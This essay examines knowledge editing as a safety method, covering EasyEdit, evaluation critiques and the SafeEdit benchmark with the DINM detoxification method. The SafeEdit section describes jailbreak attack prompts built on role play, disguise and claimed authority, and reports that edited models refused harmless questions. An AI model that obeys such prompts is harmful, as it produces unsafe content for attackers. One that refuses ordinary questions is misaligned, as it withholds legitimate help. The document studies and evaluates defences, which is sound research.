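# Ningyu Zhang on knowledge editing as a tool for safer language models

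## Ningyu Zhang's case for knowledge editing

Knowledge editing is a set of techniques for changing a trained language model's answers on one subject without changing its other answers. A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and retraining it to correct one mistake takes a lot of computing power. Editing methods instead alter a small part of the model or add a separate component. Researchers first used editing to correct errors and outdated facts. Some of them now also propose it as a safety tool for removing harmful answers, social bias or private data.

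Ningyu Zhang, a computer scientist at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, China, is one of the researchers who propose this. He works on language technology and on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. His research group, ZJUNLP, lists him as an associate professor in the university's College of Software. His frequent co-author Shumin Deng heads the team's branch in the School of Artificial Intelligence, according to the university's 2026 overview of that school's research teams, *人工智能学院科研团队情况介绍表*.

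Zhang's views on editing come from papers with several authors, and readers can seldom tell who wrote what. Two papers are partial exceptions. *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and Deng, 2024) lists him as the presenter of the introduction, preliminaries and closing discussion of a half-day conference tutorial. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a long survey with its own experiments, records that he drafted the introduction and conclusion.

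In their tutorial, Zhang and colleagues argue that language models make factual errors, can produce harmful text and lack information about events after their training, and that retraining them is slow and expensive. They write that editing adjusts a model in targeted areas without harming its performance elsewhere. Because editing can remove toxic information from a model, they call it a viable way to deal with security and privacy problems. They add that misapplied edits could make a model produce harmful content.

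### What an edit changes

*EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. An editor wants a model to answer "Joe Biden" when asked who the president of the United States is. After the edit, the model should also give the new name when asked about the country's "leader", and it should answer unrelated questions as it did before.

The survey puts this formally. Write θ for the original model, k for the piece of knowledge to change and F for the editing procedure, so that the edited model is θ′ = F(θ, k). Two conditions then apply:

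θ′(k) ≠ θ(k)

θ′(k′) = θ(k′) for every k′ other than k

Taken literally, these conditions do not quite describe what an editor wants. The upper line requires only a different answer, which could still be wrong. The lower line rules out any other change, but a new president usually means a new First Lady, and Zhang and colleagues expect a good edit to change the model's answer about her too. They distinguish inserting new knowledge, modifying old knowledge and erasing it. Of the three, they connect erasure most directly with safety, since it covers bias, "noxious knowledge" and confidential data.

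Many editing methods rest on a particular reading of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each word's position separately. If x is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position, the feed-forward layer computes

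FFN(x) = ReLU(x·W₁ + b₁)·W₂ + b₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are tables of parameters, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that this calculation works like a memory with keys and values. Each column of W₁ is a key, and multiplying x by it gives a large number when the text fits a certain pattern. Each row of W₂ is a value, which makes certain next words more likely. The output is the sum of the values, each weighted by how strongly the text activates its key. On this view, text about the American presidency activates a few keys whose values make a certain name more likely, and rewriting those values changes the name.

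That picture is a hypothesis, and the survey contains evidence against its simplest form. Zhang and colleagues applied causal tracing, which estimates how much each internal state contributes to an answer, to facts about the Japanese pop group SMAP. They traced the fact that SMAP was created in Japan, a related question about its language, and an unrelated fact about what type of group it is. All three led to roughly the same layers, so the researchers concluded that tracing seems to find the area connected with the entity rather than the whole fact.

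### Methods and software

Editing methods differ in how much of the original model they change. SERAC and IKE change none of its parameters. SERAC stores edits and uses a classifier to check whether a question falls under one of them. If it does, a smaller, separate model answers. IKE puts the new fact into the prompt, along with examples of when to apply it and when to keep the old answer.

MEND uses a small auxiliary network trained to turn the correction signal from one example into a change to the model's parameters. ROME and MEMIT are locate-then-edit methods, which use causal tracing to find where a fact is stored and then calculate new parameters for that location. ROME rewrites one feed-forward matrix, while MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

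Wang and colleagues measured what these methods cost on LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters.

| Method | Where the edit goes | Time for ten edits | Graphics memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | external model | 8.5 seconds | 42 GB |
| IKE | prompt | 4.6 seconds | 52 GB |
| MEND | feed-forward layers | 6.4 seconds | 46 GB |
| ROME | feed-forward layer | 188 seconds | 31 GB |
| MEMIT | feed-forward layers | 169 seconds | 33 GB |

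The times cover the edits themselves. SERAC and MEND also need their auxiliary networks trained beforehand, which ROME and MEMIT do not.

Before EasyEdit, each of these methods came with its own code and input format. EasyEdit, a free Python package that Zhang's group launched in 2023, gives them a common interface. The user picks a model and a method, enters a question and the desired answer, and can add rewordings and unrelated questions as checks. The package returns the edited model with scores for how well the edit worked. It can apply one edit, a batch, or a sequence in which each edit builds on the last. Undoing an edit was harder. In mid-2024, EasyEdit's documentation listed a rollback for only one method, GRACE, which keeps its edits in a separate codebook.

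The group released a second version, *EasyEdit2*, in April 2025 (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It uses a different approach called steering, which shifts a model's internal activations while it runs and leaves its parameters unchanged. In the basic method, the software runs the model on pairs of examples, one showing the wanted behaviour and one the unwanted, and uses the difference between the activations as a steering vector. It then adds this vector, multiplied by an adjustable strength, to the model's activations whenever the model produces text. Users can combine vectors or take them from a shared library.

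Xu and colleagues say the original EasyEdit makes permanent, fixed changes to particular answers, while EasyEdit2 makes changes that can be adjusted or removed. EasyEdit2 can also change traits that are hard to state as facts, such as sentiment, personality or the length of a model's reasoning. One of their demonstrations again uses the presidency, this time changing the answer from Biden to Trump.

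The move to steering gives up an advantage that Zhang and colleagues claim for direct edits. They write in the survey that even a user with access to the model's weights cannot circumvent changes to the parameters. That would matter for models that anyone can download, because whoever runs such a model can leave out a steering vector. But the claim seems too strong, since a user who has the weights can edit or train them again. Zhang and colleagues also concede in the same passage that the side effects of direct edits "are not under control", since nobody understands the underlying mechanism well.

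### Editing against fine-tuning, retrieval and unlearning

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues argue for editing by comparing it with the alternatives. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, usually changes many parameters. They object that it takes a lot of time and memory, tends to overfit when examples are few, and can make a model lose knowledge it already had. Variants that train only a small set of parameters need less time and memory, but Zhang and colleagues see them as ways to improve performance on a task, not to change a chosen piece of knowledge. Retrieval supplies the model with relevant documents for each question. They call it a temporary solution because the documents may contain irrelevant material that misleads the model, and because retrieval doesn't give precise control over which information changes. Machine unlearning, which removes the influence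 of chosen training data, can only remove knowledge, while editing can also add or correct it.

In the survey's summary table, editing is the only technique with a tick for precise control. The ticks record the authors' judgment, which their experiments complicate. They tested eight methods on Llama-2-7b-chat using KnowEdit, a benchmark they had assembled from six datasets. The best overall performer was FT-M, a form of fine-tuning that trains a single feed-forward layer on the desired answer. When correcting invented statements in biographies, FT-M succeeded every time and left 93% of the answers to unrelated questions unchanged, while ROME succeeded in 96% of cases and left 63% of unrelated answers unchanged. On recent facts from Wikidata, the ranking partly reversed, with MEND preserving 95% of unrelated answers and FT-M 64%.

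FT-M weakens the distinction between editing and fine-tuning. It does not refute the idea of targeting a chosen layer, because it trains the layer that ROME's causal tracing picked out. The distinction between editing and retrieval is equally weak, since the survey treats retrieval as a rival technique but also counts methods such as IKE, which retrieve examples and put them in the prompt, as editing.

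The benchmark's only erasure test is the one closest to a safety task. The edited model had to answer "I don't know" to questions about private information without changing its other answers. With ROME, the model said "I don't know" 85% of the time but kept only about half of the answers it was meant to keep. With MEND and SERAC, it never said "I don't know." Zhang and colleagues say that current methods cannot handle this task properly.

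### Toxicity, bias and private data

Yunzhi Yao, then a doctoral student in the group, drafted the survey's section on trustworthy AI, which covers toxicity, bias and privacy. The section criticises fine-tuning on harmless examples as a remedy for toxicity because it needs costly human labelling and fails under malicious rewording. It presents editing as an explainable alternative that adjusts only some of the parameters. However, the editing methods then available mostly suppressed individual words, and a model that cannot use words related to bombs also cannot tell someone not to build one. Yao and the co-authors therefore want edits that work on meaning and permanently remove harmful concepts. They are more cautious about bias, and expect that prejudice built into the training data will also require better data and changes to model design.

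The conclusion, which Zhang drafted, compares editing to neurosurgery, because skills and information in a model are so interwoven that nobody can fully assess what an edit has affected. It recommends combining editing with stronger security, more openness and better accountability. The broader impacts statement says editing's most significant contribution is what it can teach researchers about how models store knowledge. The survey therefore makes more modest claims about editing's value for safety than its comparison table suggests.

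Later papers show how far the group has stretched the range of targets. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, with Zhang as a co-author, tried to edit stereotypes out of four language models. Their training material consists of sentences in three versions. One example is "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", with "determined" in place of "soft" as the version against the stereotype, and "fish" as a meaningless one. As in MEND, auxiliary networks learn to produce changes to a few feed-forward layers. Their training minimises

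L = L_d + λ·L_r

The debiasing loss L_d measures the gap between the probabilities the edited model gives to the stereotyped version and to its opposite. The retention loss L_r measures how much the edit changes the probability of the meaningless version, and λ sets the weight of L_r.

The edits reduced the measured bias. Before editing, Llama3-8B preferred the stereotyped sentence in 72% of the gender examples, where an unbiased model would score 50%. Afterwards it scored 49%, and the scores for race and religion also came close to 50%. Some results fit the abstract's claim of little to no impact on general capabilities better than others. Accuracy on a commonsense test hardly changed, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it fell from 70% to 65%. The language-modelling score, which records how often a model ranks a meaningful sentence above a meaningless one, dropped by 10 to 13 percentage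 points on Llama3-8B, even though the retention loss was meant to protect this ability.

The group's entry to a 2025 competition on unlearning targeted private data. In *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had to make a seven-billion-parameter model forget certain documents and invented biographies, with telephone numbers and addresses, while it remembered others. They trained one version that forgot too much and another that forgot too little, then merged the two. This method is a form of training, not an edit in the narrow sense. The entry came second among 26 teams, scoring 0.487 overall to the winner's 0.706.

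The team's findings from inspecting its own model are more interesting than the rank. When asked for an email address it was meant to forget, the model printed the digit 6 over and over. It did the same when asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Its score on 50 common-knowledge questions had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35.

The standard measures did not detect this damage. One is a membership inference attack, an attempt to infer from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. The ideal score is 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and the merged model scored 0.501 in the team's own tests. Another, ROUGE, measures the overlap between a model's output and a reference text, so a long answer in different words can pass even if it contains a secret address. Xu and colleagues warn that the two measures together are not enough to show that unlearning has succeeded.

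### The safety case as four premises

Zhang and his co-authors do not lay out their safety argument step by step. The following version is a reconstruction from their papers:

1. The unwanted behaviour sits in parameters that researchers can find.
2. Changing those parameters is cheap.
3. The change holds for new inputs.
4. The rest of the model is unharmed.

The other claims are much easier to believe if harmful behaviour is stored in a small part of the model that can be found, but they do not strictly depend on it. IKE changes no parameters, and MEND does not need to trace where a fact is stored, so an edit may work even if the theory of storage behind ROME is wrong. Even an edit in the right place may not be safe. The survey cites experiments in which the neurons that held one memorised text tended to matter for others as well.

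The claim that editing is efficient is the easiest of these to check, and the timings above support it for single facts. EasyEdit's documentation makes a stronger claim about safety, that one example is usually enough to correct toxic behaviour and that the edited model can then withstand a variety of malicious inputs. This breadth matters more for safety than for facts. If an edit about the presidency fails on a reworded question, one user gets an outdated name, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon has good reason to keep rewording the request until the edit fails.

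## What counts as a successful edit

Whether an edit appears to hold for new inputs depends on which inputs researchers test. Zhang's group presented a standard set of tests in *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which compares the main editing methods and lists Zhang as last author.

### Four measures

One of the examples in that comparison concerns a man called Watts Humphrey. The original model answers that he attended Trinity College, and the edit changes this to the University of Michigan. Reliability is the share of edits after which a model gives the new answer to the exact question edited, here "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" For n edits, each tested separately, it is

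Reliability = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[θ′ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

where xᵢ is the edited question, yᵢ is the new answer and θ′ᵢ is the model after edit i. The bracket counts as 1 if the model's answer matches yᵢ and as 0 if it doesn't.

Generalization is the same average taken over rewordings, such as "Where did Watts Humphrey go to university?" Locality compares the edited model's answers to unrelated questions with the original model's answers, whether or not those were correct. If the original model wrongly gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the edited model should still do so after an edit about Humphrey.

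Yao and colleagues added portability, which covers questions whose answers follow from the new fact. If an edit changes Humphrey's university to Michigan, the model's answer to which city he lived in as a student should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. Some portability questions replace the subject with another name for it, such as "ping pang" for table tennis. Others reverse the relation, so that after an edit making Babur the father of Nebaioth, the model should name Nebaioth as Babur's son. For questions like the one about Ann Arbor, the researchers tried to keep only cases where the model could already supply the linking fact, such as the university's location, so that a wrong answer is less likely to come from lacking that fact.

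### High scores and weak portability

The 2023 comparison used two datasets. ZsRE consists of questions, with rewordings produced by translating them into another language and back. CounterFact replaces true facts with false ones to which a model initially assigns low probability, and it tests locality on similar subjects. Most of the experiments used T5-XL (three billion parameters) and GPT-J (six billion), and a few used OPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B. All four models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

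The table shows percentages for single edits to GPT-J on ZsRE, with the portability tests in the last three columns. T-Patcher, which was not included in the earlier comparisons of resource use, adds new neurons to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake it corrects.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Other name | Reversed relation | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
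| SERAC | 90 | 90 | 100 | 18 | 1 | 6 |
| IKE | 100 | 100 | 59 | 89 | 93 | 55 |
| MEND | 98 | 98 | 97 | 42 | 0 | 11 |
| ROME | 99 | 95 | 99 | 37 | 46 | 51 |
| MEMIT | 99 | 87 | 100 | 28 | 48 | 53 |
| T-Patcher | 97 | 95 | 96 | 97 | 34 | 3 |

SERAC has the widest gap, scoring at least 90% on the first three measures and under 20% on every portability test. Yao and colleagues blame its classifier's errors and the limited ability of its separate answering model, which had 162 million parameters compared with GPT-J's six billion.

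IKE, which only adds text to the prompt, did best on portability overall, although T-Patcher beat it when the question used another name for the subject. A model with the new fact in its prompt can use it in either direction, whereas the parameter edits mostly changed what the model said about the subject. But the added text also affected unrelated answers, and IKE's locality was only 59% on ZsRE and 36% on CounterFact. The other methods had a similar weakness that the standard locality test did not detect. When the researchers placed the edited statement before an unrelated question, SERAC's locality fell to 39% and MEND's to 33%.

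ROME reached 99% reliability on GPT-NeoX-20B but 22% on the smaller OPT-13B. The gap came from how ROME calculates its change, not from model size. ROME solves a set of equations that require the model to output the new fact exactly while changing outputs for ordinary text as little as possible. Solving them requires inverting a matrix of statistics about the layer's usual inputs. On OPT-13B this matrix has no inverse, so the equations have no unique solution, and an approximate one worked poorly. MEMIT relies on the same step, and its reliability dropped from 77% on GPT-NeoX-20B to 8% on OPT-13B.

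ROME's locality on OPT-13B was nevertheless 99.7%. An edit that does almost nothing will leave unrelated answers unchanged, so high locality is little evidence of a successful edit unless reliability is also high.

### Letting the model finish its answer

Even the high reliability scores depended heavily on how researchers marked the answers. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to correct models' wrong answers to questions from three standard question-answering datasets. The edited Llama-2-7b-chat answered an average of 38.5% of these questions correctly across six editing methods, compared with about 96% in earlier studies.

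The earlier studies, including the group's 2023 comparison, used a procedure called teacher forcing. If the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, the test supplies "Wilhelm Conrad" before the model has to predict "Röntgen", so an early mistake cannot affect the rest of the answer. The test also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer and gives partial credit for matching words. None of this is possible when a real user asks a question, because it requires knowing the answer in advance.

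Yang and colleagues instead put an instruction before the question, let the model write until it stopped by itself, and had another language model judge the result. In this test, one edited model repeated Röntgen's full name over and over. Average reliability also fell on the old ZsRE questions, from 96% to 44%, so harder questions explain little of the drop.

Their controlled tests on Llama-3-8b suggest that cutting the output to the right length made the largest difference. On plain questions, ROME's reliability fell only from 98.5% to 96.7% when the model had to continue from its own words. When the model also had to end its own answer, the judge's score fell from 95% to 48%. Many of these models gave the right answer and then kept generating text. This is a different failure from keeping the old fact, but a user would still see the errors that followed. Putting an instruction before the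 question brought GRACE's score close to zero, even with the output cut to the right length.

### Negated questions

A model can also give the right answer for the wrong reason. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) suspected that edits teach a model to connect a name with a word, whatever the sentence says about them. In one example, they edited a model to give the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue as English instead of French. They then prompted it with "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" and checked whether it still continued with "English".

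They also ran the test the other way round, editing a model with the statement that her mother language is *not* English and then asking what it is. With the two matching cases, this makes four combinations. They tested these with nine locate-then-edit methods on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, making 2,000 edits per dataset in batches of 100. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B produced the target word after editing with MEMIT. A model that had learned the meaning of the edits would score high when edit and question match and low when they don't.

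| Dataset | Both positive | Positive edit, negated question | Both negated | Negated edit, positive question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 97.8% | 81.5% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 94.8% | 83.5% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 79.0% |
| Wiki-Counterfact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 73.7% | 43.6% |

The other eight methods gave similar results. Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the calculation behind these edits. In simplified form, a locate-then-edit method looks for a change Δ to a matrix W such that

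(W + Δ)·k ≈ m

Here k is the model's internal state at the last part of the subject's name, "Darrieux", and m is a state that leads the model to output "English". These models process text from left to right, so k is the same whether "is" or "is not" comes next. The calculation rewards the model for outputting "English" and never penalises it for doing so in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues compare this to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture of a panda makes an image classifier label it a gibbon.

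A second test supports their explanation. They asked the edited models whether a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" was true. After editing with MEMIT on Multi-CounterFact, Qwen2.5-7B completed the original sentence with the new answer 93% of the time but called the statement true in only 37% of cases. Llama-3-8B called it true in 65%.

The paper's claim that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets is too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, Llama-3-8B gave the target word to negated questions only 4% to 8% of the time, although editing with a negated statement still often had the opposite of its intended effect. The negation results also lack a baseline from unedited models, which may handle "not" badly too. The researchers tested each model after 2,000 edits, so the figures don't show the effect of a single edit. But the high scores on the other three datasets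 are hard to reconcile with the idea that these edits insert a fact, and none of the four standard measures would have revealed the problem.

### Putting the fact in the prompt

If changing parameters produces such narrow results, a developer could leave them alone and give the model the new fact when it needs it. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve editing methods with Selective Contextual Reasoning, a simple retrieval system that does this. Every model had to write its own answers, without teacher forcing.

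In one experiment, the researchers edited 100 facts from ZsRE, one at a time, in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. ROME reached 36% reliability and 18% portability. AlphaEdit, a newer locate-then-edit method designed to protect a model's other knowledge, reached 43% and 9%. The simple retrieval system reached 85% and 42%, and IKE, which is given the relevant fact instead of retrieving it, reached 94% and 39%.

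Reasoning models add a difficulty because they may abandon an edited answer as they reason. One model, edited to name Dagobert as the father of Eteocles, a figure in Greek myth, first answered Dagobert but then changed its answer to Clovis I, which is neither the edited answer nor the traditional one, Oedipus.

Prompts have a large advantage on reliability, but even with the fact in the prompt, the models failed most of the portability questions in this experiment, except with one method, ICE, which reached 57%. The study's locality scores are less informative. By the usual definition, an unedited model should score 100%, because its answers are compared with its own, but here it scored 15.5%, so the test evidently marked answers against a reference. Prompts also have a drawback for safety, since they are as easy to leave out as a steering vector.

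Some of Zhang's regular co-authors have reached similar conclusions about the tests. In *Reflection on Knowledge Editing*, a 2025 blog post they call a progress report, Yao, Chen and colleagues write that high scores on reworded questions are not enough to show that a model has absorbed a fact. They note that an edited model may name a company's new chief executive when asked directly but name the old one when the question comes up inside a story. Zhang did not sign the post, so it is not evidence of his view.

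### Better tests and broader training

Zhang's group accepted part of the criticism quickly. On 4 March 2025, about two weeks after the Mirage paper appeared, the group added that paper's evaluation method to EasyEdit and thanked its first author, Wanli Yang, for contributing to the work. The group wrote that the new method "better aligns with real-world requirements". EasyEdit also kept the old teacher-forced scoring, so readers still have to check which method a study used.

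The group addressed weak portability in *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which Zhang co-authored. They studied questions that combine two facts. In one example, an edit changes the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from American to British. Edited models give the new country when asked directly, but still answer "Washington D.C." when asked for the capital of his country of citizenship.

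According to Yao and colleagues, a model handles such a question in stages. Its early layers work out the country, its middle layers carry that result to the end of the question, and its later layers find the capital. To test this account, they replaced the model's internal representation of the country with that of another country. For instance, a model asked for the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is should answer "renminbi" if China replaces France. These replacements had the expected effect in 85% of cases on Llama-3-8B and 97% on Qwen2.5-7B.

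If the account is right, an edit confined to a few layers can easily come at the wrong stage. ROME and MEMIT change early layers, so they can miss a fact that the model needs only in the second step. WISE changes a late layer, and the model may already have used the old fact in the first step by then.

CaKE therefore trains the model to use the new fact at different stages. For an edit that makes someone a citizen of Japan, one generated exercise mentions a book with Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and asks which page that person's country is on. The method uses a technique called LoRA to train small matrices added across all the model's layers. On one version of MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine two to four facts, CaKE raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 57%, compared with 28% for LoRA training on the plain facts, 18% for ROME and 12% for MEMIT. The average gain over existing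 methods was about 20%.

This is good evidence that portability can improve, at least for questions of this type. Yao and colleagues did not study reversed relations, and they tested answers given without step-by-step reasoning. CaKE also lacks much of what made editing distinctive, because it generates new training material for each fact and trains every layer.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that fine-tuning seemed to edit models poorly because researchers trained a model on each fact until it had memorised it, then moved on to the next. When they instead went through the whole set of facts several times, as in ordinary training, and changed nothing else, FT-M's reliability on 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and its generalization rose from 67% to 92%. Both measures were based on answers the model wrote itself.

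The team's full method, LocFT-BF, also trains in small batches and chooses a suitable part of each model to update. It reached about 99% reliability or more after 3,000 edits in all nine combinations of model and dataset. Generalization was much weaker on CounterFact, where the test puts irrelevant text before the question, at between 12% and 40%. The main results show that fine-tuning makes edits reliable, but they do not include portability, so they don't show whether a model can reason from what it has learned.

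The experiments also bear on whether researchers can find where a model stores a behaviour. Yang and colleagues trained one location at a time, across every layer of three models, and training almost any location was enough for the model to learn the new facts with near-perfect reliability. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact was stored at the edited location.

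## Removing harmful behaviour: SafeEdit and DINM

Methods such as ROME look for a fact at the point where the subject's name appears. Many harmful requests contain no such name, and the harm lies in the whole answer rather than in a single word. In *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to adapt editing to detoxification, which means making a model refuse harmful requests and stop producing harmful text. Zhang is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. The paper introduced a benchmark called SafeEdit and an editing method called DINM.

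### The SafeEdit benchmark

SafeEdit covers nine kinds of unsafe content: offensive language, bias, physical harm, mental harm, illegal activity, unethical conduct, privacy violations, pornography and sensitive politics. GPT-4 wrote 60 harmful questions for each kind, 540 in all, including one about where to sell stolen art.

The researchers combined these questions with 48 attack prompts, text added to a harmful request to get past a model's refusal. Most came from websites and earlier papers. Thirty-eight of them rely on pretence, such as role play. The others disguise the task, claim special authority or try to put the model in a certain mood. Each entry also has a safe answer from GPT-4 and a usually unsafe one from an older OpenAI model. The test set has 1,350 entries, and its questions and attack prompts do not appear in the training set.

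The group trained a classifier to mark the answers, using 1,800 responses that people had labelled safe or unsafe. It was right about 97% of the time on labelled responses kept back for testing.

Defence success is the share of edits after which the model responds safely to the same attack used in the edit, and is similar to reliability in factual editing. Four further tests measure generalization with the harmful question alone, the same question with a new attack prompt, a new question with the same attack prompt, and a new question with a new attack prompt. The benchmark also checks the edited model's fluency, its answers to general-knowledge questions and its summaries of news articles.

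### How DINM works

DINM stands for Detoxifying with Intraoperative Neural Monitoring, a name borrowed from the monitoring of a patient's nerves during surgery. The method needs one harmful request with a safe and an unsafe answer. It first runs both answers through the model and picks the layer where the internal states differ most:

ℓ* = argmax over ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(safe) − h_ℓ(unsafe)‖₂

Here h_ℓ is the model's internal state after layer ℓ, and the double bars denote the distance between two states. In the chosen layer, DINM alters only the second feed-forward matrix, which holds the "values" in Geva's account. Wang and colleagues call this matrix the toxic region.

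The method then trains that matrix for ten steps while every other parameter stays fixed. Training minimises

L = c·L_e + L_c

L_e = −log P′(Y | X, S)

L_c = KL( P′(· | q, S) ‖ P(· | q, S) )

P and P′ are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to an answer. X is the harmful request with its attack prompt, Y is the safe answer and q is an ordinary request. L_e falls as the safe answer becomes more likely. The penalty L_c grows as the edited model's response to the ordinary request becomes less like the original model's. The weight c, set at 0.1, balances L_e and L_c. S is a fixed suffix prompt telling the model to give the correct answer if the request is reasonable. DINM adds it to every request during the edit and afterwards.

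DINM uses the unsafe answer to help choose the layer, but not to train the model. It therefore trains the model to refuse, and its formula does not directly penalise harmful content.

### The 2024 results

Over the four generalization tests, LLaMA2-7B-Chat gave safe answers 43.5% of the time on average before a DINM edit and 86.7% afterwards. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, the average rose from 47.3% to 96.8%. The best rival editing methods reached 74% and 66%, respectively. An edit on one kind of harm also carried over to the other eight, with safe-answer rates above 70% on LLaMA2 and above 95% on Mistral. Both models are now obsolete, and each result comes from a single edit to a fresh copy of the model.

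The edits lowered Mistral's question-answering score from 51.2 to 47.5 and its summarisation score from 16.4 to 13.0, while LLaMA2 lost about two points on each. The edited models sometimes refused harmless questions. When asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court, they typically apologised and said they had no opinions. They also tended to repeat themselves. In one published example, the edited Mistral declines to help sell stolen art and then repeats a sentence about the law until the answer ends. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems but call the overall impact relatively minor.

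They also compared DINM with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safe answers and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. SFT and DPO used the benchmark's whole training set, while DINM used one example. In the table, "defence" is the average for two tests, one with the harmful question alone and one with a new question and a new attack prompt.

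| Method | LLaMA2 defence | LLaMA2 question answering | Mistral defence | Mistral question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 55.2 | 48.0 | 51.2 |
| SFT | 81.3 | 54.6 | 87.5 | 10.3 |
| DPO | 84.2 | 50.1 | 93.7 | 6.1 |
| DINM | 92.2 | 51.6 | 97.1 | 42.9 |

DINM's lead on LLaMA2 is less certain than it looks. The main table gives the average of three edits as 92.2, but the paper's appendix gives their scores as 84.3, 87.5 and 92.8, which average 88.2. The weakest of the three is level with DPO. On Mistral, the methods differ strikingly in question answering, which SFT and DPO almost destroyed. This may reflect those training runs more than the methods, because DPO lowered LLaMA2's score by only five points.

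### What the suffix prompt contributes

The main comparison is between the original model and one with both an edit and a suffix prompt. The group also tested the edit and the prompt separately to measure the effect of each. The averages below differ slightly from the four-test averages above because they include a fifth measure, defence against the exact attack used in the edit.

| Set-up | LLaMA2, five tests | LLaMA2, new question and attack | Mistral, five tests | Mistral, new question and attack |
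|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.7 | 21.2 | 46.1 | 48.7 |
| Suffix prompt only | 64.8 | 55.3 | 71.6 | 74.8 |
| Edit only | 81.7 | 52.2 | 80.3 | 60.6 |
| Both | 88.6 | 77.5 | 96.6 | 93.6 |

On LLaMA2, the prompt alone adds 21 points to the five-test average and the edit alone adds 38, but together they add 45, less than the sum of 59. The pattern on Mistral is similar. Because the effects overlap, it is impossible to say how much of the combined improvement comes from the edit.

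The edit does more on average than the suffix prompt, largely because it almost always stops the attack it was trained on. The test closest to what an attacker would do pairs a new question with a new attack prompt. There, the suffix prompt alone did better than the edit alone on both models, though it is only a sentence added to the request and requires no training. Adding the edit to the suffix prompt still gained about 20 points.

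Removing the penalty for changing ordinary answers made little difference. Defence rose slightly on both models. The average for fluency, question answering and summarisation rose by half a point on LLaMA2 and fell by less than a point on Mistral.

### Does the location matter?

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the choice of layer matters. Editing a randomly chosen layer instead lowered the five-test average from 96.6 to 67.9 on Mistral and from 88.6 to 80.3 on LLaMA2. They conclude that locating the toxic region is very important.

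Results in the appendix complicate this. DINM's rule picked the last of Mistral's 32 layers for all 1,350 test entries, and the "random" layer was the first. Editing layer 15 gave 76.7 and editing layer 31 gave 77.6. The researchers read these scores as improving with closeness to the toxic layer, but the two scores are almost the same even though layer 15 is 17 layers from the chosen layer and layer 31 is next to it. All these versions kept the suffix prompt, which scored 71.6 without any edit, so editing the first layer was worse than editing nothing, and editing layer 15 or 31 added only five or six points.

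Editing the last layer clearly worked best for Mistral with these settings, but that doesn't show that harmful behaviour is stored there. Each layer adds to the state it receives, so differences between two texts can build up with depth, and choosing the layer with the largest difference may favour late layers whatever the texts are about. Also, no later layer can undo an edit to the last one. A fairer comparison would choose the learning rate, the size of each training step, separately for each layer.

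Earlier work on facts had separated these two questions. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts in GPT-J and then edited the model at different layers. The tracing results barely predicted where ROME would work best. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

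Hase and colleagues' result shows that some layers can be much better to edit than others for reasons unrelated to where the information is. DINM's ablation fits that explanation as well as the idea of a toxic region. The result does not refute DINM's rule, because Hase and colleagues studied facts and used a different method to locate them.

### Erasing or bypassing

The paper's boldest claim is that SFT and DPO leave the model's toxic region intact and steer activations around it, while DINM removes some of the toxicity itself. If this is true, a new attack could reactivate the behaviour after DPO but not after a thorough edit.

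The idea builds on *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), in which Andrew Lee and colleagues argued that DPO works by dampening a few "toxic neurons" without removing them. Following their approach, Wang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal states, to recognise toxic online comments. They measured how closely the columns of the edited matrix resembled the probe's direction for toxicity. On Mistral, SFT and DPO hardly changed this resemblance but greatly changed the activations flowing into the matrix. DINM reduced the resemblance by 2.72% and left the activations unchanged.

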